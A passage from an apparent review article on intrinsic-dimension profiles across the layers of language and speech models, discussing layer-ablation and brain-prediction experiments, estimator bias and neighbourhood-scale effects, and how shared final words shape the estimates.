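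The early subject clusters may partly reflect repeated text. MMLU supplies only five example questions per subject, so prompts on the same subject probably contained the same five. When prompts had no examples, the match between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that all abstract information appears at one depth. Recognising that a prompt is about chemistry may take much less processing than working out the answer.

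In their translation study, Acevedo and colleagues looked for shared meaning in Llama 3.1 8B and found the best match between translations at about 59 per cent of the depth, or roughly layer 19. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, the peak that Cheng and colleagues found was mostly over by layer 20. The two groups draw the boundary between the peak and the low stretch differently, so the best layer for translations could count as the end of the peak or the beginning of the low stretch, depending on the rule for drawing the boundary and the inputs.

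In DeepSeek-V3, layers at about 60 per cent of the depth were also among the best for translations. Acevedo and colleagues then compared this model's vectors for photograph captions with an image model's vectors for the photographs. The match improved until about 60 per cent of the language model's depth and then levelled off, so the shared meaning did not disappear in later layers.

### What both camps can accept

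The gradual rise of the homology scores in protein models and the lasting accuracy of the probes in language models both fit an account in which early layers build up much of the abstract information while the ID is high. A trained probe can usually read this information by the falling side of the peak. As the ID drops, differences irrelevant to the label may shrink, so that inputs with similar meanings become neighbours. In models that have to reproduce details of their input, the last layers may then break up those neighbourhoods.

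Doimo and colleagues propose a related compromise, which treats ID peaks as boundaries between stages of processing. Abstract information can lie on both sides of a boundary, as their subject and answer clusters did, so neither high nor low ID has to be the mark of abstraction. The proposal leaves open whether the extra dimensions at the peak help the model extract meaning or are a by-product of the change between stages.

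## Does anything beyond correlation tie the peak to language processing?

Some experiments go beyond correlation, but they tie language processing to the layers at the peak, not to their high ID. In most of the models Baroni and colleagues examined, removing a peak layer was especially disruptive after deeply nested sentences. In a separate study, training a speech model to predict brain activity raised its ID. But random features with a very high ID predict brain activity poorly, and training the same speech model another way improved its predictions of brain activity without raising its ID.

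### Matched sentence pairs

Baroni and colleagues compared sentences that use nearly the same words but differ in how hard they are to process. They mainly contrasted clauses placed side by side (coordination) with clauses placed inside one another (subordination). A short example is the pair "Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering" and "Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering". In the second sentence, Quinn is rejoicing about the driver's faltering. The main experiment used longer sentences, with four clauses each.

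Another contrast is between right-branching sentences, where the relative clause comes at the end ("The boy chased the dog that was barking"), and centre-embedded ones, where it separates the subject from its verb ("The dog that the boy chased was barking"). People find centre-embedded sentences harder to follow. The last contrast is between ambiguous and clear attachment. In "the friend of the mother who gave birth", either the friend or the mother could have given birth, but replacing "friend" with "boy" leaves only one sensible reading.

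The first two contrasts had 50,000 pairs each, and attachment had 10,880. All six models (7 to 14 billion parameters) had higher average surprisal on the harder version of each contrast. Baroni and colleagues located each model's main ID peak using ordinary Wikipedia text, then computed separate ID profiles for the easier and harder sentences.

| Contrast | Harder version | Where the harder version has the higher ID |
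|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | subordination | from within the peak, or just before it, onwards (much earlier in Qwen) |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | centre-embedding | mostly before the peak; in four models the order then reverses |
| Clear and ambiguous attachment | ambiguous | at most depths, by a small margin |

Only the first contrast clearly fits the idea that the peak is where models work out sentence structure. It is well controlled because the two sets contain the same nouns and verbs in the same order. The result is also not specific to "and", since sentences joined by "or" also had a lower ID than those joined by "that". However, the difference was usually weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two, so the ID clearly reflects nesting only when there is a lot of it.

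Baroni and colleagues suggest that the early difference for centre-embedding reflects a simpler operation, matching a subject to its distant verb. They attribute the later reversal to their use of last-token vectors. Right-branching sentences, unlike centre-embedded ones, end inside a nested clause, so after the peak they may behave like the subordinated sentences. In support of this, sentences with an easy relative clause in the middle, such as "The dog that was barking chased the boy", did not have a high ID after the peak. These explanations are plausible, but the depth at which the difference should appear does not follow from the general prediction that harder sentences have a higher ID.

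Information Imbalance, which measures how well neighbours in one set of vectors predict neighbours in another, also distinguished subordinated from coordinated sentences. In five of the six models, the subordinated sentences predicted the coordinated ones better than the reverse, starting at about the depth of the peak. This makes sense if the model adds information about which clause belongs inside which. Right-branching and centre-embedded sentences, which mean nearly the same thing, predicted each other equally well. The subordination effect was small, though, with scores no higher than about 0.1 in either direction.

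### Removing one layer at a time

Baroni and colleagues then intervened in the models by removing each layer in turn, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. The score for layer $l$ is the share of sentences after which the model still predicts the same next token:

$$A_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(-l)} = \hat{y}_i\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the intact model's prediction after sentence $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(-l)}$ is the prediction without layer $l$. The bracket is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If 8,000 out of 10,000 predictions are unchanged, the score is 0.8.

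Removing a layer generally changed more predictions after subordinated sentences than after coordinated ones. In Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Mistral, the score for subordinated sentences also dipped when the missing layer was in the peak. (An appendix says Mistral's dip was for coordinated sentences, which conflicts with the main text and may be a slip.) Qwen had a similar dip just after its peak. Gemma had one late in the peak, but it was stronger for coordinated sentences. A finer measure, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, gave similar results.

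This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that what the peak layers do affects the model's output. The effect is also selective, since the other contrasts showed no such dip, only the large effects of removing the first or last layers. The dip should have appeared there too if the peak layers were simply important for everything.

The other contrasts also show that a difference in ID is not a general guide to which layers matter. Centre-embedded sentences had a higher ID than right-branching ones before the peak, but removing those early layers did no more damage to the centre-embedded sentences than to the right-branching ones.

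The experiment also does not manipulate ID itself. Removing a layer takes away all its computations, including any unrelated to its dimension, and gives the next layer an input it never received in training. Baroni and colleagues point out that a changed prediction is not necessarily a worse one. They call the experiment a proof of concept for a causal link between an ID peak and a layer's effect on behaviour. A more cautious conclusion is that, in four of six models, the layers where the ID peaks do something that matters for nested sentences, though they might do it equally well with a lower ID.

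### Layers that predict brain activity

Researchers can also judge what a language model's layers contain by having a person and the model process the same story, then testing how well each layer predicts the person's brain activity. The middle layers usually predict it best. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Emily Cheng, Aditya Vaidya and Richard Antonello asked whether ID explains this.

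The brain data came from two kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels, was used with three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. Electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes placed directly on the brain, was used with nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast.

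For each voxel or electrode $v$, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello fitted a linear formula that turns a layer's vectors into a predicted response:

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = w_v \cdot x(t) + b_v$$

For fMRI, $x(t)$ combines the layer's vectors for what the person heard in the few seconds before time $t$, because blood oxygen responds slowly. The weights $w_v$ and the constant $b_v$ are fitted to part of the recordings. The formula is then used to predict the rest, and the layer's score is the correlation $R$ between predicted and measured responses. The ID estimates come from separate samples of general text or speech, so they describe how each layer represents language in general rather than these particular stories.

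Across all layers of six language models and three speech models, the rank correlation between ID and brain prediction was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG. Within single language models, it was between 0.82 and 0.97 in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the fMRI comparison for the smallest Pythia model, at 0.33. In all nine models, the layer with the highest ID was within four layers of the one that best predicted the average brain response.

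Next-token prediction improved all the way to the last layer of every language model tested, while brain prediction was best at 40 to 70 per cent of the depth. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that brains and language models resemble each other because both predict upcoming words. If that were the reason, the layers that best predict the next token should also best predict the brain. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also put ID and surprisal, a measure of next-token prediction error, into one statistical model. Surprisal explained nothing about the fMRI scores beyond what ID explained. For ECoG, surprisal had some effect, but ID's effect was about four times as large.

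The correlations within single models are weaker evidence than they look, because any two smooth curves that rise and then fall will be highly correlated if their peaks are close together, and neighbouring layers are not independent observations. Linear dimension also correlates with brain prediction about as strongly as ID does. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), a forerunner of this study, found correlations with brain prediction in four language models of 0.85 to 0.96 for ID and 0.86 to 0.96 for linear dimension, measured by PCA at the 99 per cent threshold.

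Changes during training provide a somewhat stricter test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, ID and brain prediction rose together, with correlations across layers and training stages of 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. The ID peak also moved during training and settled at or next to the layer that best predicted brain activity, so position in the network can't explain the match. But a model improves in many ways during training, so a shared upward trend would produce a high correlation even if the two had little to do with each other.

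Cheng and Antonello interpret the pattern as two phases, in which a model first builds a rich description of its input and then narrows it to a prediction. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and the layers' next-token predictions began to improve sharply at the same layer. That sharp change supports the idea of a boundary between the phases, although the change was more gradual in Pythia.

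A separate group has since found a similar correlation in conversation. Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, studied seven Japanese speakers who talked with a partner while in an fMRI scanner. They used three models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. ID correlated strongly with how well a layer predicted brain activity, both when participants spoke and when they listened, as long as the model received at least the previous four seconds of dialogue. The correlation tended to be stronger for listening in auditory areas and for speaking in areas that control movement.

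### Training a speech model on brain data

To go beyond correlation, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello trained the smaller version of the speech model WavLM to predict fMRI responses. They chose this model because its brain predictions relied most on low-level properties of sound. They trained through layer 9 of its 12 layers, with a separate copy for each of the three listeners.

Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *BrainWavLM* and found that it improved average brain prediction by 12.5 per cent. Prediction got worse in the early auditory areas, which suggests that the model shifted away from raw sound. Training on vectors from the language model LLaMA instead of brain data improved brain prediction by 11.1 per cent.

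Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello repeated both kinds of training and measured the intrinsic dimension. They estimated semantic content by testing how well each layer could predict a standard set of word vectors, in which words with similar meanings lie close together.

| What layer 9 learned to predict | Brain prediction | Semantic content | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI responses | rose | rose | rose |
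| Llama-3-8B's vectors for the same input | rose | rose | did not rise |

They emphasise the first row and conclude that brain prediction, semantic content and ID are causally related. But the training raised all three, so the result doesn't show that the higher ID helped the model predict the brain.

The second row, which appears only in an appendix, is more informative about ID. It shows that a layer can gain semantic content and predict the brain better without any rise in ID. This also weakens their claim that good brain prediction requires a high ID, but does not refute it, since the layer's ID may already have been high enough before training. The result comes from one layer of one small speech model, so it would be worth repeating in a language model with a clear peak.

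### Random features with a high ID

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also tested whether a high ID is enough on its own to predict brain activity. They gave each word a random vector and passed it through a fixed random transformation (random Fourier features), which mixes the numbers and applies a wave-shaped function. The resulting features contain no learned knowledge of language, but longer output vectors give them a higher ID. They tried five lengths from 128 to 2,048 numbers and used each set of features to predict brain activity, just as they had with the layers of a real model.

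A higher ID always came with better prediction, but the gains were tiny. The fMRI score levelled off at an $R$ of about 0.04 once the ID passed 150, whereas the best layers of the trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower ID. The ECoG results were similar. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that high ID is probably a by-product of learning rich features of language, some of which happen to help predict brain activity.

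The experiment is convincing evidence that high ID is not sufficient. It also comes fairly close to changing ID while holding content fixed, because all five sets of features start from the same kind of arbitrary word vectors. Even the small improvement may come partly from having more numbers to fit. But the random features don't process language, so the experiment can't show whether a trained model needs a high ID to do so.

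Earlier work on vision helps explain why the number of dimensions is a poor guide by itself. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) showed that the error in predicting brain responses depends on how a model's variance is spread over directions and how well those directions line up with the responses. In their data, the effective dimension, which measures only the spread, was not well correlated with the error. Better alignment was often the main reason for a lower error. Effective dimension measures linear dimension, not ID, but the same reasoning applies to random features, which vary in many directions that have little to do with language.

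It also casts doubt on a suggestion in the 2024 workshop paper. Cheng and Antonello proposed combining several layers into a representation with a higher ID than any single layer, and expected it to predict brain activity better. That might work if the layers contain different useful information, but a higher ID alone would probably improve the predictions little.

### Where ID and brain prediction come apart

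Two other studies from 2026 found that ID and brain prediction do not always peak at the same layers. Bavaresco and colleagues used captions to predict brain responses to photographs. Their predictions were best just after the last stretch of high ID, at layers 26 to 29 of Qwen3 Embedding and layers 31 to 35 of KaLM Embedding. The best layer also depended on the measure and the brain area. When they compared which photographs had similar representations in the brain and in Qwen3, the match was best at layer 24 for areas that respond to faces and bodies, but at layer 31 for areas that respond to places.

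Bavaresco and colleagues see this as consistent with the idea that brain prediction depends on abstract meaning. The result fits less well with the claim that the highest-ID layers predict the brain best, and it resembles what Valeriani and colleagues found in the low-ID stretch after the peak. But it is hard to compare with the podcast results, because the eight participants looked at photographs and never saw the captions, and both models had extra training in representing the meaning of whole texts. The ID estimates also came from 5,436 captions, six for each of 906 photographs, instead of from general text. Many of a caption's nearest neighbours may therefore describe the same photograph, which could affect where the ID peaks.

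Yang, He and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used fMRI data from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and compared the data mainly with versions of BERT, an older type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Neither ID nor surprisal tracked how well the models predicted brain activity from layer to layer. The models predicted much the same brain areas at every depth, and context-sensitive vectors did not consistently do better than fixed word vectors.

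Yang and colleagues think that brain prediction depends largely on word meanings, which every layer preserves. If they are right, a high brain score is weak evidence that a layer has built anything abstract. Their results come from BERT, which reads in both directions and has a different training task from the models that Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used, so they may not apply to those models. Yang and colleagues also averaged brain activity over 416 fairly large regions, which could hide differences between layers that are visible in single voxels.

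### The missing experiment

Testing whether high ID itself has any effect would require changing a layer's ID while holding its content fixed, or changing its content while holding its ID fixed. No published study of language models appears to have done either without confounds. The speech model trained on Llama's vectors comes closest to the second, but it was a control and wasn't designed to test this.

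Other attempts change too much at once or measure something else. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) describes an attempt to change ID by strengthening particular features while the model generates text. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's vectors into many separate features. This shows whether a feature raises or lowers the ID of the resulting text, but it also changes the text's content and style.

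*TopoNets* (2025) describes networks whose neighbouring units behave alike, as neighbouring cells in the brain often do. This similarity lowered the networks' effective dimension, but performance did not correlate significantly with dimension in either image or language models. Networks may therefore be able to work with fewer dimensions. However, the language models were small, and the study measured linear dimension, not how ID changes across layers.

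Nakagi and colleagues tested which kinds of information in a model help predict brain activity, and their method could be adapted to test whether the ID peak depends on linguistic information. The method erases a chosen kind of information, such as parts of speech, so that a linear probe can no longer recover it, while changing the vectors as little as possible. If someone erased syntactic information throughout a model and the ID peak remained, that would show that the peak doesn't depend on syntactic information that a linear probe can read.

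It is easy to change the ID of a set of stored vectors without changing their content, because stretching some directions and shrinking others can alter the estimated ID without losing information. This is much harder in a working model, because the later layers were trained on the original vectors and might fail simply because the new ones are unfamiliar.

One test would be to train a model with a penalty for high ID in its middle layers, so that the later layers could adapt to the lower ID. If the model predicted text as well as before, and probe accuracy for syntax and meaning levelled off at the usual depth without an ID peak, the peak would be unnecessary. If the model's ability to handle nested sentences declined before its other abilities did, that would be the best evidence so far that the extra dimensions contribute to language processing.

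## How much does the profile depend on the estimator and the neighbourhood scale?

The height of an ID profile depends a good deal on the estimator, but its general shape has stayed the same under most of the changes researchers have tried. Whether the peak stays at the same layer is less certain, because few comparisons report that layer as a number. Claims about processing phases depend mostly on the profile's shape and the peak's location. Height matters for other claims, such as that larger models have higher peaks.

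### How the main studies chose a scale

Valeriani and colleagues computed TwoNN estimates on progressively smaller subsets of their data. The estimates changed least between one half and one eighth of the data, so the researchers reported the values for one quarter, about 6,300 proteins or 22,500 images. Using more distant neighbours instead of smaller subsets gave similar results.

To test the assumption of constant density, they used a method that finds how far from each point the density stays roughly the same. On average, it stayed so over the first six neighbours, and TwoNN uses only two. However, once three quarters of the points are removed, a point's second remaining neighbour is on average its eighth in the full dataset. If the six neighbours were counted in the full dataset, the reported estimates rely on neighbours slightly beyond the range where density is roughly constant.

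Cheng and colleagues picked $k$, the rank of the nearer neighbour in GRIDE, by eye from powers of two, and used one value for all layers. In the example they show, Pythia on the Pile, all the plotted layers had a flat stretch around $k = 32$. The first number in each cell is the $k$ for ordinary text, and the second is the $k$ for shuffled text:

| Model | Bookcorpus | The Pile | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
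| Llama | 32 / 128 | 64 / 128 | 64 / 16 |
| Mistral | 64 / 128 | 128 / 256 | 64 / 32 |
| OLMo | 32 / 8 | 32 / 128 | 32 / 16 |
| OPT | 16 / 16 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Pythia | 32 / 32 | 32 / 64 | 32 / 16 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, then, ordinary and shuffled text were also measured at different scales. The difference in scale probably doesn't explain why shuffled text has such a low ID, because $k$ was the same for both versions of Bookcorpus in OPT and Pythia, and the peak for ordinary text was still well above the one for shuffled text.

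The comparison of model sizes is less reliable. Cheng and colleagues used $k = 32$ for the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but $k = 16$ for the one with 12 billion. The peak rose only a little between the two larger models, so the change in $k$ might account for some of that rise. The training comparison has a similar problem, since $k$ was 4 at the earliest checkpoint for two of the three corpora and 32 or 64 at the later checkpoints.

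### What halving and doubling k can show

Cheng and colleagues recomputed the profiles with half and with twice the chosen $k$. The curves kept their shape in all five models, and the values changed very little. The results therefore don't depend on the exact $k$, which they picked by eye. But they picked it from a range where the estimate was already flat, so nearby values were likely to agree.

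The check also covers a narrower range of distances than of $k$ values, because the distance to the $k$-th neighbour grows roughly as $k^{1/d}$, which is very slow when the ID, $d$, is large. In a layer with an ID of 20, the 64th neighbour is only about 7 per cent farther away than the 16th, and the 128th is only about 27 per cent farther away than the first. With an ID of 6, as on the protein plateau, the 64th neighbour is about 26 per cent farther away than the 16th. The check is therefore weakest at the peak, where the ID is highest.

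Such a check leaves several possibilities open. The maximum could move to another layer at much smaller scales, where noise matters more, or at much larger ones. Layers may also have different flat ranges, so a single $k$ would suit some better than others. With last-token vectors, $k$ can also determine whether a neighbourhood contains only texts that end in the same word.

Schulte and Rügamer tested smaller scales by computing GRIDE profiles for versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia on 10,000 WikiText prompts, with $k$ doubling from 1 (TwoNN) to 32. Averaged over the six values of $k$, the profile rose in the early layers of all three models. Baroni and colleagues also found a peak in the middle layers with TwoNN, though on longer passages. The rise therefore does not require a $k$ near 32. However, the average does not show whether the six profiles peak at the same layer.

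The neighbourhood scale can change a conclusion even when the estimator stays the same. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the final image vectors of many vision models, using an MLE in which $k$ is the rank of the farthest neighbour used. The estimated ID fell as $k$ grew. With small neighbourhoods, models with a lower ID were better at classifying ImageNet photographs and at predicting people's brain responses to images. Both correlations weakened as the neighbourhoods grew.

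The study then estimated the ID within the 1,000 nearest neighbours of a single image, where the correlations were stable for a range of $k$. A control with randomly chosen images suggested that the smaller sample did not explain this stability. Because the study compares models rather than layers within a model, it provides no direct evidence about ID peaks. But if the choice of $k$ affects which models appear to have a low ID, it could also affect which layers do.

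### Comparing estimators on the same layers

The clearest numbers come from Mabrok, who applied TwoNN and an MLE to the same layers of six small language models:

| Model | TwoNN at the peak | MLE at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT, 125 million | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 21.7 | 27.0 |
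| Pythia, 1 billion | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The MLE peaks are 20 to 39 per cent higher. Mabrok attributes the gap to the MLE's known upward bias in small samples. Averaging the local estimates inflates the result by at most 12.5 per cent if $k$ is at least 10, so with neighbourhoods of that size it could not explain the whole gap.

The choice of estimator also affects conclusions about the effect of model size. The larger model in each family has a peak only 2 to 7 per cent higher by TwoNN, but 10 to 17 per cent higher by the MLE. The TwoNN result supports Mabrok's conclusion that peak ID is remarkably consistent across models. However, TwoNN could easily miss a modest difference, because with about 1,800 vectors per layer, random error alone can move an estimate of 20 by about 0.9 in either direction.

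The two estimators agreed much better on the shape of the profile. From layer 1 onwards, their estimates rose and fell together in all six models. They disagreed at layer 0, the input to the first layer, where the MLE gave inflated values. Mabrok excluded this layer when locating the peaks, which is reasonable, but layer 0 is the natural baseline for the early rise. The size of that rise therefore depends on the estimator and on the layer where the curve starts. The vectors came from every position in each passage, so the agreement may not hold exactly for last-token vectors.

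Joshi and colleagues compared more methods on a wider range of models. They used four estimates: the MLE with each of its two kinds of average ($k$ from 12 to 24), TwoNN without the largest 10 per cent of ratios, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours. They report similar trends for all four, with a hump in the middle layers. This is good evidence about the profile's shape, because the methods use neighbourhoods of quite different sizes.

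The comparison of estimators is weaker evidence about the peak in the residual stream, because it used the outputs of the MLP blocks. The residual stream's smoother profile also makes the maximum harder to locate. Some datasets were small. The smallest had 872 prompts, so a neighbourhood extending to the 40th neighbour covered nearly 5 per cent of the data, compared with 0.6 per cent for one extending to the 64th neighbour in a sample of 10,000.

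Neither study establishes whether the estimators put the maximum at the same layer. Mabrok tabulates the heights of the peaks but not their positions, and Joshi and colleagues compare the curves visually. A difference of one or two layers would hardly matter for a peak that covers 14 layers, but it would matter for a claim that the peak coincides with a sudden change in a probe's accuracy.

Researchers also differ in where in the block they record the vectors. Valeriani and colleagues recorded them just after each block's first normalisation step, which rescales every vector, while Cheng and colleagues took them from the residual stream. In iGPT-L, Valeriani and colleagues found consistent profiles whether they recorded the vectors after the normalisation or after the attention step.

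### Why high dimensions come out too low

In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are too far away for the estimators' assumption of constant density to hold. If 10,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly in $d$ dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a central point is at a distance of roughly

$$r \approx 10{,}000^{-1/d}$$

| True dimension | Distance to the nearest neighbour, from the centre | Points in the outer tenth of the radius | Rough TwoNN estimate at the surface |
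|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 65% | 9 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 88% | 17 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 99.5% | 34 |
| 100 | 0.91 | almost all | 55 |

Most points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface, where the problem is worse. Part of every neighbourhood there falls outside the ball, where there are no data, so the estimate comes out too low. The last column is calculated from the volume shared by the ball and the neighbourhood of a point exactly on its surface. The values are approximate, and points farther inside would have slightly higher estimates.

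Schulte and Rügamer found the same pattern in simulations. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the MLE with $k = 20$. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Using other values of $k$ did not remove the shortfall. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in ambient spaces of different dimensions made little difference, so the long vectors of a language model are not in themselves the cause.

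Collecting more data helps very little. In 50 dimensions, raising the sample from 10,000 points to a million would reduce the distance from a central point to its nearest neighbour only from 0.83 to 0.76 of the radius. Reducing it to a tenth of the radius would take $10^{50}$ points.

This also limits what a stable range can show. In the 50-dimensional example, thinning the data to a quarter would lower the rough estimate at the surface only from about 34 to 32. The curve of ID against scale would look almost flat, although both values are far below 50. A flat curve is therefore better evidence for the protein plateau's ID of 5 to 7 than for a peak ID of 30. The peak estimates are safer to read as lower bounds, at least where uneven density is a bigger problem than noise.

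### Could the bias flatten, shift or create a peak?

If underestimation depends only on the true dimension, it makes the contrast between a peak and the low stretch after it look smaller than it is. In the rough calculation, a true rise from 20 to 100 would appear as a rise from 17 to 55. The layers' ranking by dimension would stay the same, so the maximum would not move, and a truly flat profile would still look flat.

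Schulte and Rügamer point out that comparisons between layers are meaningful only if the bias is consistent. The bias can differ between layers because the size of the underestimate also depends on how the points are spread out. Suppose a layer's cloud has 50 dimensions, but 30 of them are a tenth as wide as the other 20. Distances between neighbours then depend almost entirely on the 20 wide directions, and with 10,000 points TwoNN would give about 18. The estimate would rise to about 34 if the next few layers made all 50 directions equally wide, and fall back if later layers narrowed the 30 directions again. The profile would have a clear peak, although the true dimension was 50 throughout.

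Ansuini and colleagues brightened digit images, which stretched the data cloud along a single direction and sharply lowered its estimated ID. A transformer's layers could likewise stretch some directions and shrink others.

A much smaller error can move a maximum. On a broad peak, neighbouring layers may differ by only one or two dimensions. At an ID of 20, a systematic error of 5 per cent that affects one layer and not the next is enough to reverse their order. Agreement between the estimators rules out errors peculiar to one formula or neighbourhood size, but not errors of this kind, because all the estimators rely on nearest-neighbour distances and can be wrong in the same way.

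### What a reported profile should include

A profile at one value of $k$ omits most of what a reader needs to judge it. A better plot would be a grid showing the estimate for every layer at every scale, from $k = 1$ to a few hundred, and marking the peak layer at each scale. If the peak stays within a layer or two, its position does not depend on the scale, but if it drifts steadily, its position is partly a product of the chosen $k$. The grid would also show whether each layer has a range of $k$ over which its estimate is flat, and whether the $k$ used for all layers falls inside that range. Neighbour distance changes slowly with $k$ in high dimensions, so the plot should also give the typical neighbour distance.

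An analysis should vary sample size separately from $k$. The first neighbour in a random quarter of the data is about as far away as the fourth neighbour in the full set, so GRIDE estimates at these two settings should be similar, apart from random error. If they differ by more than that, something other than the average distance is affecting the result, such as a few pairs of points unusually close together. If the estimate keeps rising as the sample grows, its value should not be treated as a fixed property of the layer, even if the peak stays in the same place.

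Measuring how much the peak's position and height vary requires repeated samples. Cheng and colleagues divided each corpus into five partitions, which give a good estimate of the variation in height and could also show how often the maximum falls at each layer. Repeated sampling matters most for small datasets. The 95 per cent interval around a TwoNN estimate of 20 is about ±1.3 with 872 independent ratios, compared with ±0.4 with 10,000.

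Researchers could estimate the bias by running the estimator on artificial clouds of known dimension, with the same number of points as the real sample and a similar spread along each direction. Evenly filled balls give a first idea of how far the estimate falls short, but they leave out the differences in spread that could create a hump. If artificial clouds of one fixed dimension, each matched to the spread of a different layer, reproduced the hump, it would not be evidence of a change in dimension.

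So that others can repeat the estimate, reports should also state which neighbour $k$ refers to, how the local values are averaged, how many large ratios are discarded, where in the block the vectors come from, and which layers are missing. Schulte and Rügamer, for instance, left the last layer out of most of their later plots because a final normalisation step changes it drastically. When a study compares several estimators, a table of the peak layer for each one would be more useful than another set of similar-looking curves.

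## How much does the profile depend on the input data?

The input data can change the height of an ID profile, reverse the order of two profiles and sometimes alter their shape. Much depends on how many texts end in the same word, because such texts tend to be near neighbours. The peak in the middle layers is more robust and appears in a wide range of general text, though not in every narrow set of sentences. It also appears when the point cloud consists of the tokens of one long text, but in that case shuffling the words raises the peak instead of lowering it.

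### Varying the number of final words

Osman and colleagues varied the number of final words to find out why matching those words had reversed the ID ranking of nouns and prepositions.

They took passages from WikiText-103, each with three complete sentences and part of a fourth, which they cut off at a chosen noun. They built 11 datasets of 10,000 passages each, ranging from one where every passage ended in the same noun to one where every passage ended in a different noun. The preceding sentences varied in every dataset.

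They estimated the ID of the last-token vectors with GRIDE at six scales, from $k = 16$ to $k = 512$. The farther neighbour has rank $k$ and the nearer one has rank $k/2$, so their $k = 128$ matches $k = 64$ in Cheng and colleagues' work. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

At every scale, the datasets split into two groups. Those with few nouns had a low ID throughout the network, though within this group, datasets with fewer nouns had a higher ID. Those with many nouns had a high ID throughout, which increased with more nouns up to a ceiling. One dataset fell between the groups, with an ID near the low group's in the early layers and in the high group's range by the last ones.

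### Why the change begins at N/k words

The explanation depends on counting neighbours. Suppose that $N$ texts end in $n$ different words, with $m = N/n$ texts for each word. Any one text then has $m - 1$ others that end in the same word. Suppose also that texts with the same final word lie closer together than texts with different final words. GRIDE compares the distances to two neighbours, so there are three cases:

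1. If $k < m$, both neighbours can end in the same word as the text itself. The estimate measures how the vector for one word varies with its context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime.
2. If $k/2 < m \le k$, the nearer neighbour can end in the same word, but the farther one can't. The estimate mixes two kinds of distance.
3. If $m \le k/2$, both neighbours must end in other words. The estimate measures how different words are arranged relative to one another, which is the global regime.

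The change therefore begins when $m = k$. Substituting $N/n$ for $m$ gives

$$n_{\text{transition}} = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 texts and $k = 128$, the change begins at about 78 words and is complete at twice that number, about 156. Five of the datasets show what this means at $k = 128$:

| Different nouns | Texts per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | same noun | same noun |
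| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun |
| 100 | 100 | same noun | different noun |
| 250 | 40 | different noun | different noun |
| 2,500 | 4 | different noun | different noun |

At $k = 16$ the change begins at 625 words, and at $k = 512$ it begins at about 20.

The same counting gives the smallest possible share of the $k$ neighbours that end in a different word:

$$\rho_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{m-1}{k}\right)$$

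This explains the ceiling. At $k = 512$, the share is 99.4 per cent with 2,500 nouns and 99.8 per cent with 5,000, and the ID curves for the two datasets are almost identical.

If the rule is right, the ID should depend only on the ratio $k/m$. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against this ratio at layers 5, 21, 30 and 36 of Qwen3-8B. The curves for all six scales collapsed onto a single curve, which rose at the predicted point, although the match was noisier at layer 36. The rule has no adjustable constants, so they could not have tuned it to fit.

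The change also came at the predicted point in seven other models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The result also held with the Levina–Bickel estimator, and with a dataset that added verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns.

Part of this result is arithmetic, since a text that shares its word with only 99 others cannot have 128 same-word neighbours in any model. The experiment also shows that same-word texts do fill the neighbourhood below that limit of 99, and that the estimated ID changes markedly above it.

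The rule also explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions. In the unmatched comparison, each preposition had about 230 texts on average, but each noun had fewer than four. At $k = 128$, most of the preposition texts were probably in the local regime and the noun texts in the global one. The comparison was therefore between differences among thousands of nouns and differences among uses of a single preposition. After matching, both classes had 400 texts per word, so both were in the local regime. Prepositions had the higher ID in this comparison, which suggests that a preposition's vector varies in more ways with its context than a noun's does.

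The reason fewer nouns give a higher ID in the local regime is less clear. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger sample of each noun reveals more of the directions in which its vector varies. Estimator bias may also contribute. With 400 texts per noun, a neighbourhood of 128 points covers about a third of the noun's cloud, and much of it may extend past the cloud's edge, which lowers the estimate. With 10,000 texts for one noun, a neighbourhood of that size covers only about 1 per cent of the cloud. This bias could produce the difference in ID even if every noun's cloud had the same true dimension.

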